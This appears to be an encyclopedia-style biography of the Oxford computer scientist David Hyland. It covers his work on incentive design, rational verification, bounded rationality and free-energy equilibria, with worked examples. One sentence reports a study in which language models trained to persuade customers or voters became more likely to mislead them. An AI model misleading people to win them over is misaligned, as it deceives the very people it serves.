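# David Hyland: career and research on incentives, bounded rationality and multi-agent AI

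## Education in Sydney and doctoral training at Oxford

David Hyland is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. He studies incentives in multi-agent systems, where several agents, such as people, firms or computer programs, interact and each chooses its own actions. In his doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), he studies how to harness self-interest so that many agents together reach a good outcome. Some of his co-authors work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

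Hyland uses "incentive" to mean anything that causes an agent to act in a particular way, including money, reputation or a sense of purpose. He concentrates on incentives because no single party can control every member of a large system. An outsider cannot rewire people's brains and usually cannot rewrite the programs that other people run, but can often change what each of them stands to gain or lose. Hyland borrows an example from Adam Smith, in which the butcher and the baker provide dinner out of self-interest, so the diner need not rely on their kindness.

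### Student projects in Sydney

Hyland was an undergraduate at the University of Sydney and stayed for an honours year, an extra year of research and advanced courses that Australian universities offer after a bachelor's degree. On his Oxford staff page, he describes four projects from that time, each in a different field.

He began by researching blockchains, first on a summer scholarship and then as a research assistant. With Gauthier Voron and Vincent Gramoli, he measured the performance of a consensus algorithm called DBFT on the Corda blockchain. A consensus algorithm lets computers that keep copies of one ledger agree on the next entry, even if some of them crash or send false messages.

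Hyland then started a project on agent-based models of immune cells with Peter Kim, a member of the University of Sydney's Applied Mathematics Research Group. In these models, each simulated cell follows its own rules, and the population's behaviour emerges from interactions between cells. Hyland programmed the models in two dimensions and animated them.

In the summer before his final undergraduate year he was an intern in bioinformatics at the Kinghorn Cancer Centre. There he automated the tuning of a program's settings by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which the best value can lie. He also rewrote an algorithm for nanopore DNA data so that the processor could apply one instruction to several pieces of data at once. (Nanopore machines read DNA from changes in an electric current as the strand passes through a tiny hole.)

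The honours project went furthest into mathematics. Under Zhou Zhou, Hyland studied and implemented an algorithm for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning in continuous time. The University of Sydney includes his thesis, "Exploratory optimal control: Applications to reinforcement learning", among the recent ones in its *Financial Mathematics and Statistics Honours Student Handbook 2025* (2025). In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It has to divide its effort between exploiting the best action it has found so far and exploring others that may turn out better. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, treat this trade-off for a program that acts at every instant and not in separate steps. (Their Zhou is Xun Yu Zhou, a different person from Hyland's supervisor.)

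Their device is to let the program choose a probability distribution over actions and to pay it a bonus for spreading its bets. The bonus is a weight λ times the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Leaving time aside, the program picks the distribution π that maximises

∫ r(u) π(u) du − λ ∫ π(u) ln π(u) du,

where r(u) is the reward for action u. The solution makes π(u) proportional to exp(r(u)/λ). Suppose the reward is −(u − m)², so that m is the best action and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. The solution is then a bell curve with its centre at m and a variance of λ/2. A large λ produces wide exploration, and as λ shrinks to zero the program settles on m alone. Hyland's later Path Divergence Objective, a decision rule that trades utility against the cost of departing from prior beliefs and habits, has a similar build, with one term for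 reward and another for information.

### The doctorate and Wooldridge's field

Hyland took a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in the Department of Computer Science as a member of St Cross College. Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez supervised his thesis, *A computational perspective on incentives in multi-agent systems*, and Dave Parker and Alessio Lomuscio examined it. The title page is dated April 2026, and Oxford's research archive gives the deposit date as 22 July 2026. In the acknowledgements, Hyland thanks Voron, Gramoli, Kim and Zhou among the teachers who shaped his early years.

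Wooldridge is the Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. He came to Oxford from Liverpool in 2012, led the computer science department from 2014 to 2021 and wrote the main textbook on multi-agent systems. Researchers in that field design programs that pursue goals on a user's behalf and may have to deal with other such programs. Hertford College, in *Professor Michael Wooldridge*, says his current research is at the intersection of logic, game theory and the theory of computational difficulty, and that its central problem is "identifying and managing the equilibria of game-like concurrent programs". Concurrent programs run side by side, and they are game-like when each has its own goal and the result for one depends on what the others do.

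Identifying equilibria means predicting what such programs will do if each pursues its goal sensibly, and managing them means changing the setting so that the predicted outcome is better. Gutierrez had already worked on managing equilibria, under the name "equilibrium design", before Hyland made it the subject of his thesis.

### A game with two equilibria

A small example, using a scoring rule from Hyland's thesis, introduces the basic ideas. Two robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy crate, and each can lift or stay idle. If only one lifts, the crate tips over. Each robot's goal is to keep the crate from tipping, so both succeed if both lift or if neither does. Lifting uses one unit of battery.

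A robot that reaches its goal scores 1 + c\* − c, where c is the cost it incurs and c\* is the highest cost it could have incurred, here 1. A robot that misses its goal scores −c. Every success scores at least 1 and every failure at most 0, so a robot always scores higher by reaching its goal than by missing it, whatever the costs. The table lists robot 1's score first.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 stays idle |
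|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Robot 1 stays idle** | 0, −1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both robots are idle, a robot that starts to lift falls from 2 to −1, so neither has a reason to move. If both lift, a robot that stops falls from 1 to 0, so this is an equilibrium too, although both would score more if both were idle. If only one lifts, it can raise its score from −1 to 2 by stopping, and the situation is unstable. The game therefore has two equilibria in fixed choices. (There is a third if the robots may act at random, with each lifting three times out of four. In most of the first half of the thesis Hyland leaves random strategies out.)

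In games of this type, called Boolean games, each agent sets some true-or-false variables and has a logical formula as its goal. In a larger example from Hyland's thesis, one robot decides whether to complete each of three tasks and another does the same for two, which makes 32 possible outcomes. Each additional variable doubles that number, so 30 variables produce more than a billion outcomes, and checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical.

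### Rational verification

Computer scientists used model checking long before they combined it with game theory. A model-checking program takes a formal model of a system and a property, and tests whether the property holds in the runs the model allows. Engineers use it to look for faults in hardware and software. In the crate example, it would give a warning because the model allows one robot to lift alone.

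Yet the crate doesn't tip in either of the two equilibria in fixed choices. Rational verification, the line of research in which Wooldridge and Gutierrez trained Hyland, uses computers to check whether a property holds in some or all equilibria of a multi-agent system. Checking for at least one equilibrium is called E-Nash, and checking for all of them is called A-Nash. For the property "the crate leaves the ground", the answer to E-Nash is yes, because the robots may settle on lifting, but the answer to A-Nash is no, because they may also settle on doing nothing.

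A program that solves either A-Nash or E-Nash can also solve the other, because a property holds in every equilibrium exactly when its opposite holds in none. To settle A-Nash for "the crate leaves the ground", one can run E-Nash on "the crate stays on the ground" and reverse the answer.

These results can depend on what we assume the agents will do. Nash's definition covers only one agent changing course at a time. If the two robots could make a binding agreement, they would both put the crate down and move from 1 to 2. Game theorists model this with the core, the set of outcomes that no group of agents can abandon with a sure gain for each member. In the crate game, the core contains only the outcome in which both robots are idle, so the hopeful answer to E-Nash does not carry over. Before the computer starts, the person doing the checking has to choose between the two definitions by judging,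 for instance, whether the agents can communicate and hold each other to a deal.

Most systems of interest also keep running, so a single round is not very informative. Researchers write their properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "eventually p" or "always q". An owner might require that the crate eventually leaves the ground, or that it never tips. Each agent's strategy is then a small machine with memory that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far.

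More expressive goals make these problems much harder to solve. The background chapter of Hyland's thesis collects known results for various kinds of game. When agents play a Boolean game repeatedly and have goals in linear temporal logic, the standard language for such goals, E-Nash and A-Nash are both complete for the class 2EXPTIME. In the worst case, the running time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the problem. If each agent instead cares only about its average payoff in the long run, while the property under test stays in temporal logic, E-Nash drops to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly not quickly. Much of the research in this field looks for similar trade-offs, where a less expressive description of the agents makes the problem feasible for a computer to solve.

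### The thesis

Hyland's thesis has two parts. In Part I, he assumes that agents are perfectly rational. He studies when a principal, the party that designs incentives so that other agents' choices serve its goal, can secure a property through contracts or taxes, how hard it is to compute the answer, and what happens when agents pay one another instead. In Part II, he studies bounded rationality, which is decision making under limits on information, computation or attention. He models how agents with these limits choose, revise their beliefs and respond to each other.

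In the introduction he imagines that this might lead to an "incentive compiler". Much as an ordinary compiler translates code into machine instructions, this software would translate a description of a system and a goal into an incentive scheme, with a proof that the scheme works. Outside parties could then audit the scheme for safety or fairness.

Hyland acknowledges that nobody can yet describe the real world, or human nature, well enough to serve as input to such a program. His complexity results suggest that any reasonably large system would require too much computation, which leaves mainly small, well-defined settings. Someone would also have to decide which outcomes are desirable and state them precisely enough for a machine, a problem he identifies with what AI safety researchers call outer alignment. The incentive compiler is best read as a direction for research, and the theorems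 in Part I show both how to approach it and how far off it is.

He gives AI as the reason for taking up the subject now. People are handing decisions to programs that interact with other people's programs, and competition among these programs can produce failures no one intended. His example is a study of "Moloch's bargain", in which language models trained to win over customers or voters became more likely to mislead them.

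Part I of the thesis has had more outside review than Part II. All four technical chapters of Part I correspond to papers at established conferences in 2023 and 2024. Three of the four chapters in Part II correspond to workshop papers from 2024 and 2025, and workshops generally review less strictly. The fourth, on attention, contains an earlier version of unpublished work with Wooldridge and the computer scientist Sarit Kraus. Hyland left five papers from his doctoral years out of the thesis, including one on rational verification for agents whose goals involve probabilities.

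## Research on incentives for rational agents, 2023 to 2024

In the four conference papers behind Part I of his thesis, Hyland and his co-authors studied how far incentives can steer perfectly rational agents.

This line of work began before Hyland's doctorate. In *Incentive Engineering for Boolean Games*, Endriss, Kraus and colleagues, including Wooldridge, added taxes to Boolean games so that rational agents would bring about a result that an outside principal wants. Their principal sees every choice, and the game lasts one round. Hyland studied what changes when the principal sees only some of the choices, when play never ends, when agents can reach their goals to different degrees, and when there is no principal and the agents pay one another.

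### Goals first, costs second

In the two papers from 2023, agents have lexicographic preferences. Like the robots in the crate example, they put reaching their goal first and consider costs only to break ties. These preferences limit the principal's power, because payments and taxes change only the costs.

In an invented example, an agent controls one variable, p, and reaches its goal whether p is true or false. Making p true costs the agent 3 and making it false costs 1, so the agent makes it false. A principal who wants p to be true can change this by offering more than 2 for it. With a payment of 2.5, making p true has a net cost of 0.5, which is less than the cost of making it false.

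If the principal cannot observe p, it cannot make a payment depend on p, and a payment the agent receives either way does not change its preference. If the principal can observe everything but the agent's goal is "not p", no payment is enough, however large.

Hyland builds this refusal into the agents' scores. Under a contract, an agent scores

1 + c\* + κ(o) − c if it reaches its goal, and

−κ\* + κ(o) − c if it misses it.

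As before, c and c\* are the agent's actual and highest possible costs. The agent receives the payment κ(o) when the principal observes o, and κ\* is the largest payment the contract offers it. Since κ(o) is never more than κ\*, an agent that misses its goal scores at most 0, and one that reaches it scores at least 1.

The model assumes, rather than shows, that agents never give up a goal for money. This assumption fits a program with a fixed task better than it fits most people, who would give up many of their goals if paid enough. Hyland's example is a group of programs that divide maths or coding problems among themselves. Each problem has a clear test of success, and solving it uses computing power.

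### Contracts under partial observation

Employers often cannot see how hard their staff work, and can pay only for what they do see. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*, a 2023 paper by Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, brought it into Boolean games. In the paper's model, the principal observes only some of the variables, and a contract sets a payment to each agent for each possible observation.

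A principal can sometimes influence a variable that it cannot see. In an example from Hyland's thesis, two agents reach their goals whatever happens. Agent 1 controls a visible variable, and its cost is 10 if it chooses "true" and 1 if it chooses "false". Agent 2 controls a hidden variable, and its cost is 1 if it matches agent 1's choice and 2 if it doesn't. Left alone, both choose "false". To make the hidden variable true, the principal can pay agent 1 more than 9 to switch, and agent 2 will switch too because matching costs less. Hyland points out that an employee who controls what the employer can see may profit from this.

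No contract can remove some other equilibria, which Hyland calls "hard". He calls an equilibrium "soft" if some contract removes it. To remove an equilibrium, the principal must give at least one agent a reason to change its choice. A payment can do this only if the principal can see the change and the agent does equally well on its goal either way. Both equilibria in the crate game are hard, because a robot that changes its choice alone tips the crate and misses its goal. A principal who wants the crate lifted therefore cannot use payments to move the robots out of the equilibrium in which both stay idle.

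Removing several equilibria at once can be harder than removing each alone. To make an agent deviate from one equilibrium, the principal may have to pay it more for a visible "true" than for a visible "false", and to make it deviate from another, the principal may have to do the reverse. No contract can pay the same agent both ways, although the principal could pay two different agents in opposite ways.

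The difficulty of computing whether a suitable contract exists depends on what the principal demands. If one equilibrium with the desired property is enough, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which means that it is among the hardest problems in that class. These problems have the form "is there a choice that holds up against every reply?", and all known methods for solving them take exponential time in the worst case. Partial observation reduces the principal's power, but the problem stays in the same class as when the principal sees everything.

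A more cautious principal wants at least one equilibrium to exist and every equilibrium to have the property. The principal therefore needs a contract under which every outcome either has the property or gives some agent a reason to change strategy. This problem is complete for Σ₃ᵖ, a class that allows one more layer of "for every" or "there is" than Σ₂ᵖ. Known methods still take exponential time, but they have to search through more possibilities. In a 2013 journal paper, Endriss and colleagues mistakenly placed the corresponding problem under full observation in the easier class Σ₂ᵖ. Hyland reports that they have since confirmed the mistake.

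Hyland's proof that the problem is at least this hard is firmer than his proof that it is no harder. The latter counts a full table of the agents' costs as part of the input, and the length of this table already grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The model's assumptions also help the principal, who knows every agent's goal and costs and has no budget limit. The payments in the proof can be as large as 2ᵐ(c\* + 1), where m is the number of variables and c\* is now the largest cost any agent could incur. With 20 variables, 2ᵐ is about a million. Hyland suggests that later work could add a principal who wants to keep payments low.

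### Static and dynamic taxes

In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023), Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge compare two ways of controlling interactions that continue for more than one round. Hyland gives the example of a junction where self-driving cars want to avoid collisions and reach their destinations quickly. The designer of the traffic lights can use a fixed timetable or let the lights respond to traffic.

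In a concurrent game, all agents act at the same time in each round, and their joint choice moves the game to its next state. Each agent has a goal in linear temporal logic and, as a tie-breaker, wants a low average cost per round over an endless run. The principal can add static or dynamic taxes. A static tax puts a fixed charge on each combination of state and joint action. A dynamic tax is set by a small machine with memory, so the same action can cost more after one history than another.

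Memory matters because early mistakes do not affect a long-run average. In one of Hyland's examples, two agents keep returning to a starting state, from which their joint choice leads to X, Y or Z. Each agent's goal is to visit X or Y infinitely often, while the principal wants them never to enter Y or Z. If they go to Z once and only to X after that, both reach their goals, and no static tax can make their average costs higher than if they had always gone to X.

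A dynamic tax can charge nothing until the agents first enter Y or Z, and then charge each of them 3 in every later round. Either agent can prevent that move by choosing differently, and the tax gives it a reason to. With this tax, every equilibrium produces the behaviour the principal wants.

If the principal needs only one good equilibrium, however, memory gives it no advantage. The principal can use static taxes to raise every action to the same cost, so that costs no longer influence anyone's choices. Every equilibrium of the cost-free game is then an equilibrium of the taxed game, and the principal only has to check whether one of them has the desired property. This is an ordinary rational verification problem, which is 2EXPTIME-complete.

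The running time of any algorithm for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem provably grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. A program that needs 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n takes about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10³⁸ when n is 7.

Hyland leaves the complexity open for both kinds of tax when the principal wants every equilibrium to be good, but he shows when a suitable dynamic tax exists. The cost-free game must have at least one good equilibrium, and a single dynamic tax must be able to remove all the bad ones. A dynamic tax can remove any one equilibrium unless every agent reaches its goal in that equilibrium and would miss it by changing the course of play.

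Hyland warns that dynamic taxes can be expensive to run and make the agents' decisions harder. The added difficulty matters because a guarantee about every equilibrium applies only if the agents reach one.

### Goals with degrees of success

In the papers from 2023, an agent either reaches its goal or misses it. In *Incentive Design for Rational Agents*, Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues (2024) used goals that an agent can reach to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote these goals in LTL[F], an extension of linear temporal logic in which a formula has a value between −1 and 1. The value of "always q", for example, is the value of q in the worst round. They also dropped the built-in lexicographic preferences, so an agent may accept a worse result in one respect for a better result in another.

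An incentive in this model resets the values of chosen variables, such as a tax rate. The principal can change these values only in fixed steps, which keeps the number of possible settings finite.

Hyland's running example is a river with two factories and a village downstream. In each round, a factory scores 0.4 if it discharges dirty water and 0.2 if it cleans the water first. If both discharge dirty water, the river gets one unit worse, and after a certain number of units it is ruined for good. If only one does, the river stays as it is. Without taxes, there is an equilibrium in which both factories discharge dirty water in every round until the river is ruined.

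A regulator can set taxes in steps of 0.2. A tax of 0.4 on discharging leaves a factory with 0, so the factory would do better to clean. A dynamic tax can target the two factories in turn, which keeps the river clean without putting the whole burden on either factory.

The principal may want to check a given scheme or design a new one, the scheme may be static or dynamic, and the target may apply to some equilibrium or to all of them. Seven of the eight resulting problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. The results also hold under two stricter definitions of stability. One requires each agent's strategy to be best whatever the others do, and the other requires that no group up to a given size can help any of its members by deviating.

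The exception is the design of a dynamic scheme that reaches the target in every equilibrium. Hyland's method for this problem takes triply exponential time (3EXPTIME), so even an input of size 3 could take more than 10⁷⁷ steps. He has proved only that the problem is at least as hard as 2EXPTIME, which has one exponential fewer, but he conjectures that the third exponential is unavoidable.

The extra computation comes from his method, which adds the principal to the game as another player whose moves are incentives and alternate with the other agents' moves. The problem then becomes a single formula in a logic that can express "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", and existing model-checking methods can evaluate it. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" can add an exponential to the running time. A problem of the form "there is a scheme such that for every equilibrium"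 requires a switch that "there is a scheme and an equilibrium" avoids.

Hyland points out that checking a scheme takes doubly exponential time only in the length of the goals, which are often short. But he gives no running times from a working program, so it is unclear how large a system the method could handle.

### Agents that pay one another

In *Endogenous Energy Reactive Modules Games* (2024), written with Gutierrez, Muhammad Najib, Giuseppe Perelli and Wooldridge, Hyland removes the principal. Each agent has a store of energy, which each action lowers, raises or leaves unchanged. An agent cannot take an action that needs more energy than it has stored. Agents care only about their goals, so energy matters to them only for what it allows them or others to do.

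Before play starts, each agent may give energy to others unconditionally. A gift helps both agents when the giver has no use for a unit of energy and the recipient could use it for a task that both want done.

An agent deciding what to give does not know which equilibrium will follow. Hyland therefore assumes that the agent ranks sets of gifts by whether it would reach its goal in all (best), some, or none (worst) of the equilibria that could follow.

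Sometimes no set of gifts is stable. In a game from one of Hyland's proofs, agents 1 and 2 have one unit each. Agent 1 can spend one unit on task x or two units on task y, and agent 2 can spend two units on task z. Agent 1 wants y or z done, and agent 2 wants x done.

With no gifts, neither agent has enough units for y or z, so agent 1 gives its unit to agent 2, who then has enough for z. This leaves agent 1 with none for x, so agent 2 gives its own original unit to agent 1. Each again has one unit, but agent 1 would do better to take back its gift, keep both units and do y. Agent 2 then takes back its gift, and there are again no gifts.

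Deciding whether stable gifts exist is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is ordinary rational verification. This holds whether agents act alone or can form coalitions, both when choosing gifts and in the game that follows. Part of the reason is that a few extra true-or-false variables can represent each agent's energy, which turns the game into one without energy.

### Other papers from 2023 and 2024

In these years Hyland also co-wrote three conference papers that are not in the thesis. *k-Prize Weighted Voting Games* (2023) is about a variant of weighted voting games. In the standard game, players have different weights and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2023) is about how to learn automata, simple machines that can track the stages of a task. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic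 Goals* (2024), Hyland, Gutierrez, Shankara Narayanan Krishna and Wooldridge returned to rational verification, this time for agents whose goals involve probabilities.

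## Bounded rationality and work with alignment researchers, 2024 to 2025

The agents in Part I of Hyland's thesis always find their best move, however long the calculation takes. In 2024 he began publishing on agents that don't always do so, partly with AI alignment researchers.

### Ties to ACS and PIBBSS

Hyland wrote two workshop papers in 2024 with Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. Filan (2024), in *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, introduces Kulveit as the group's co-founder and principal investigator, who works on the mathematics of systems that contain both humans and AIs. One of the group's early questions was how to describe an agent made up of other agents, such as a company made up of employees, whereas game theory mostly covers agents on the same level.

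In his acknowledgements, Hyland thanks Gavenčiak as a colleague, mentor and friend, and Kulveit as one of his collaborators. Gavenčiak helped with a proof in the thesis and later co-wrote a 2026 position paper with him.

A neighbouring organisation, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. In her Foresight Institute profile, co-founder Nora Ammann says it aims to study parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems and use them to build safe AI. Ammann is also a research affiliate of ACS.

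Hyland has co-authored work with ACS researchers, but there is no known public record of him holding a formal post there or any role at PIBBSS. He mentions neither in his Oxford biography, and Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* page does not list him among the six people in Kulveit's research area.

### The cost of departing from habit

Hyland's decision rule for boundedly rational agents, the Path Divergence Objective (PDO), builds on an information-theoretic account of bounded rationality by Pedro Ortega and others. Its main addition is that the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Hyland credits Ortega with laying the foundation for Part II of the thesis.

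Let h be a possible history, meaning a full sequence of states, observations and actions, and let U(h) be its value to the agent. The agent has a habitual forecast of histories, Q₀, which includes its own habitual actions. After some thought it replaces Q₀ with a new forecast and plan, Q. It chooses Q to maximise

E[U(h)] − (1/β) · KL(Q ‖ Q₀),

where E is the average under Q. The KL divergence measures how far Q departs from Q₀, and β sets how cheap such departures are. An agent with β near zero acts out of habit, and one with a very large β maximises expected utility.

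If there is only one choice to make, the rule has a simple solution: the probability of each option is proportional to

prior × exp(β × utility).

For example, a commuter might take the train one day in five by habit and drive on the other days. The train is worth 1 to her and the car 0. At β = 1, the train gets a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and the car 0.8, so she takes the train with a probability of about 0.40. At β = 5, the probability is about 0.97.

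The commuter with β = 1 does not take the train every day because the penalty for breaking her habit completely would outweigh the benefit. She would gain 1 in utility but incur a penalty of ln 5, or about 1.61, for a net score of −0.61. Keeping to her habit scores 0.20. Taking the train with probability 0.40 scores about 0.30, the best she can do.

Hyland gets from this trade-off to the PDO by turning the agent's preferences into a probability distribution as well. In this "preference model", P, a history has a probability proportional to exp(βU(h)), so the agent treats the histories it likes as likely ones. Maximising the expression above is then the same as minimising

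G = KL(Q ‖ P) − E[ln Q₀(h)].

The first term is the gap between what the agent expects and what it prefers. The second penalizes plans that lead to histories the agent would by habit consider unlikely.

This form connects the PDO to active inference, a framework from neuroscience that describes perception and action as reducing the gap between an agent's model and what it observes or prefers. If the agent has preferences about its observations and actions but not directly about the hidden state of the world, the first term of G splits into three parts. The first rewards plans likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty. The second penalises a mismatch between expected and preferred observations, and the third penalises a mismatch between expected and preferred actions. Hyland connects the third part with people's failure to act on their stated intentions, since an agent may accept a mismatch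 in actions to do better on the other two parts.

For the cost term, Hyland assumes that thinking lowers utility in proportion to the KL divergence. He cites an axiomatic argument for this measure and a physical principle that sets the minimum energy needed to process information, but neither establishes how much thinking lowers utility for a person or a computer program.

### The T-maze

Hyland compares the PDO with other decision rules in a T-maze, a standard small test of information-seeking. The agent makes two moves. One of the two side arms holds a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 4, and at the start the agent doesn't know which is which. A third arm holds a cue that shows where the reward is, but visiting it also carries a penalty.

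An agent that enters a side arm blindly gets −1.5 on average. An agent that visits the cue first and then collects the reward gets 1 minus the fee. An agent that maximises expected value therefore visits the cue if the fee is below 1 and otherwise stays where it is.

Active inference researchers usually score plans by expected free energy, which treats gaining information as valuable in itself. In Hyland's comparison, an agent that minimises expected free energy stops visiting the cue when the fee exceeds this information bonus. A "sophisticated" variant, which also accounts for how its beliefs will change later, overvalues the cue and keeps paying until the fee reaches 1.5. Above 1.5, it enters a side arm at random, learns from the result where the reward is, and collects it on the second move. This earns −0.5 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by doing nothing.

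With the PDO, the average reward changes smoothly as the fee rises. Hyland ran the rule with β between 1 and 16, and the results came closer to those of the expected-value maximiser as β grew. He also measured how much control the agents exert. The habitual policy picks among four actions at random, so a fully fixed plan requires 2 bits of information per move, or 4 in total. At a fee of exactly 1, visiting the cue and doing nothing are equally good, so an agent that is free to do either needs only 3 bits.

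Hyland presents curiosity as one of the features that the PDO explains, but in these experiments the curiosity is limited. The agent's model of the maze stays fixed, so it contributes equally to Q and Q₀ and cancels out of the penalty term. This leaves utility minus a penalty for unusual actions, so information is valuable only for the utility it helps the agent obtain. This is why a PDO agent with a large β does not give up more utility to see the cue than the cue helps it gain.

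The PDO limits how far an agent departs from its habits, but not how much it computes. Hyland's algorithm for finding the best policy has to go through every possible sequence of observations. With four possible observations per step, ten steps allow about a million sequences. He proves that no algorithm can avoid this without further assumptions. He also notes that the PDO leaves out, among other things, the costs of learning a model and of carrying out a plan imperfectly. The T-maze comparison is only between formulas, so it gives no evidence on which best describes people or animals.

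### Free-energy equilibria

When several such agents interact, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Kulveit and both of Hyland's supervisors, extended the approach to games. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its PDO by changing only its own policy. This is Nash's definition, except that each agent minimises its PDO instead of maximising expected utility.

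The two robots with the crate can serve as an illustration. With the scores of that game, if the other robot lifts with probability q, a robot scores on average 4q − 3 more by lifting than by staying idle. With no habit either way, it therefore lifts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4q − 3))).

In equilibrium p and q are equal. At β = 5 there are three equilibria. Each robot lifts almost never in the first, about 83% of the time in the second, and about 99% of the time in the third. As β grows, these probabilities approach 0, 3/4 and 1, the game's three Nash equilibria. At β = 1 there is only one equilibrium, where each robot lifts about 6% of the time.

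Habits can reverse this result. If both robots lift nine times out of ten by habit, the only equilibrium at β = 1 has each of them lifting about 95% of the time. Here a designer could move the robots out of idleness by training them in a different habit, whereas no payment could do so in the contract model for perfectly rational agents.

Hyland links these equilibria to classical ones by letting every agent's β go to infinity. When agents choose independently, the classical counterpart is Nash equilibrium. He also defines a version for agents that coordinate through a shared random signal and decide whether to follow it before seeing it. Its counterpart is the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is often easier for learning programs to reach.

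The formal results still rely on strong assumptions about the agents, who know the rules of the game, one another's utilities and one another's policies, and whose beliefs about how the world works stay fixed. Hyland makes these assumptions to keep the comparison with game theory simple. The broader framework allows agents to have mistaken models of the world, but the equilibrium theorems do not cover agents that revise such models as they play.

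### What the work offers alignment research

Hyland and his co-authors presented *Free-Energy Equilibria* at a 2024 workshop on models of human feedback for AI alignment. They argue that the framework can provide insights into alignment and into how people and AI systems interact, because it covers agents with wrong beliefs and different degrees of rationality. They also propose studying cooperation by comparing what agents do when each minimises its own free energy with what they would do if they minimised it jointly.

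The commuter shows why human feedback calls for a model of this kind. At β = 1 she drives on about 60% of days, although she would be better off on the train. An AI system that learned her preferences from her choices and assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she prefers the car. A system that knew her habits and her β could work out that the train is better for her, but it could not learn either of them from her choices alone. A second commuter who takes the train 40% of the time by habit, and does not care how she travels, would behave in the same way. To tell the two apart, the system would need other evidence, such as how each responds when the train fare changes.

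Later researchers have combined active inference with game theory, but they have not yet tested Hyland's version. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) cites free-energy equilibria, but its simulated agents minimise expected free energy rather than the PDO. Each agent keeps explicit beliefs about the others and uses them to plan. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that in games with several Nash equilibria, the group's expected free energy is not necessarily minimised. Agents pursuing their own objectives can therefore reach an outcome that is not the best for the group by the same measure, which is the gap Hyland and his co-authors proposed to study. The paper appeared at AAMAS 2025, a leading conference on multi-agent systems.

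Hyland also contributed to a broader proposal, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), with Lancelot Da Costa, Gavenčiak and others, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who originated active inference. Structure learning means working out which objects and causes a model of the world should contain, rather than only estimating numbers within a given model. The paper proposes that AI systems should learn models of the world that include other agents' models and preferences, and use them to act cautiously towards those agents. It illustrates this with a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The paper is a roadmap and does not report a working aligned system.

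### Changing beliefs

In the PDO experiments, only the agent's actions can depart from habit. Hyland and Mahault Albarracin applied the same kind of cost to beliefs in 2025. Their agent holds a belief p about which state s of the world is the true one, and receives an observation o. Its new belief q depends on how much it likes each belief, how well the belief fits the observation and how far the belief is from the old one. In the simplest version, Hyland derives

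q(s) ∝ p(s) · exp[(c(s) + α ln p(o|s)) / λ].

Here c(s) is how much the agent likes to believe that the state is s, α is the weight it gives to the evidence, and λ is the penalty for changing its mind. If c is the same for every state and α and λ are both 1, the formula becomes Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is sound, then reads a report that would have a probability of 0.2 if the company were sound and 0.8 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the investor should lower that estimate to about 10%. An investor who would like the company to be sound, with a c of 1 for that belief and 0 for its opposite, lowers it only to about 23%. If λ is 10 instead of 1, the same investor lowers it only to about 29%.

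Hyland simulated three situations. In the first, he varied the strength of the evidence shown to an agent with an initial belief of 0.3, and found that a higher λ kept the agent closer to that belief. In the second, the agent could choose which evidence to see. One item supported the belief it preferred but required a large change of mind, and the other contradicted that belief but required only a small change. Agents chose the supporting evidence when λ was low and the contradicting evidence when λ was above a threshold. In the third, two agents with the same initial belief saw the same evidence but wanted opposite conclusions. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ and α were low, and moved closer together as these increased.

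These are qualitative simulations, each with a single piece of evidence, and Hyland did not fit the model to data from people. The agents end up biased because he built in a preference for certain beliefs, so their bias is weak support for the model. The switch to unwelcome evidence is a less obvious prediction that an experiment with people could test. Hyland calls for laboratory and field studies. He also suggests presenting evidence in small steps because, he argues, large changes of mind are difficult.

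### Directing attention

With Sarit Kraus and Wooldridge, Hyland studied a way to influence people without changing their beliefs or values. In their model, an agent compares options that have several features. It gives each feature a value and each kind of feature a weight, called its salience, with the weights adding up to 1. It then scores each option by the weighted sum of its values. A principal, such as an adviser or an advertiser, can shift the weights by mentioning some features more than others.

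Hyland gives the example of a student choosing between degrees in computer science and medicine. The student values computer science at 50 for expected salary and 20 for difficulty, and medicine at 80 for salary and 10 for difficulty. With equal weights, medicine scores 45 and computer science 35. If difficulty has a weight of 0.8 and salary 0.2, computer science scores 26 and medicine 24. The student has learned nothing new and still values each salary and level of difficulty as before.

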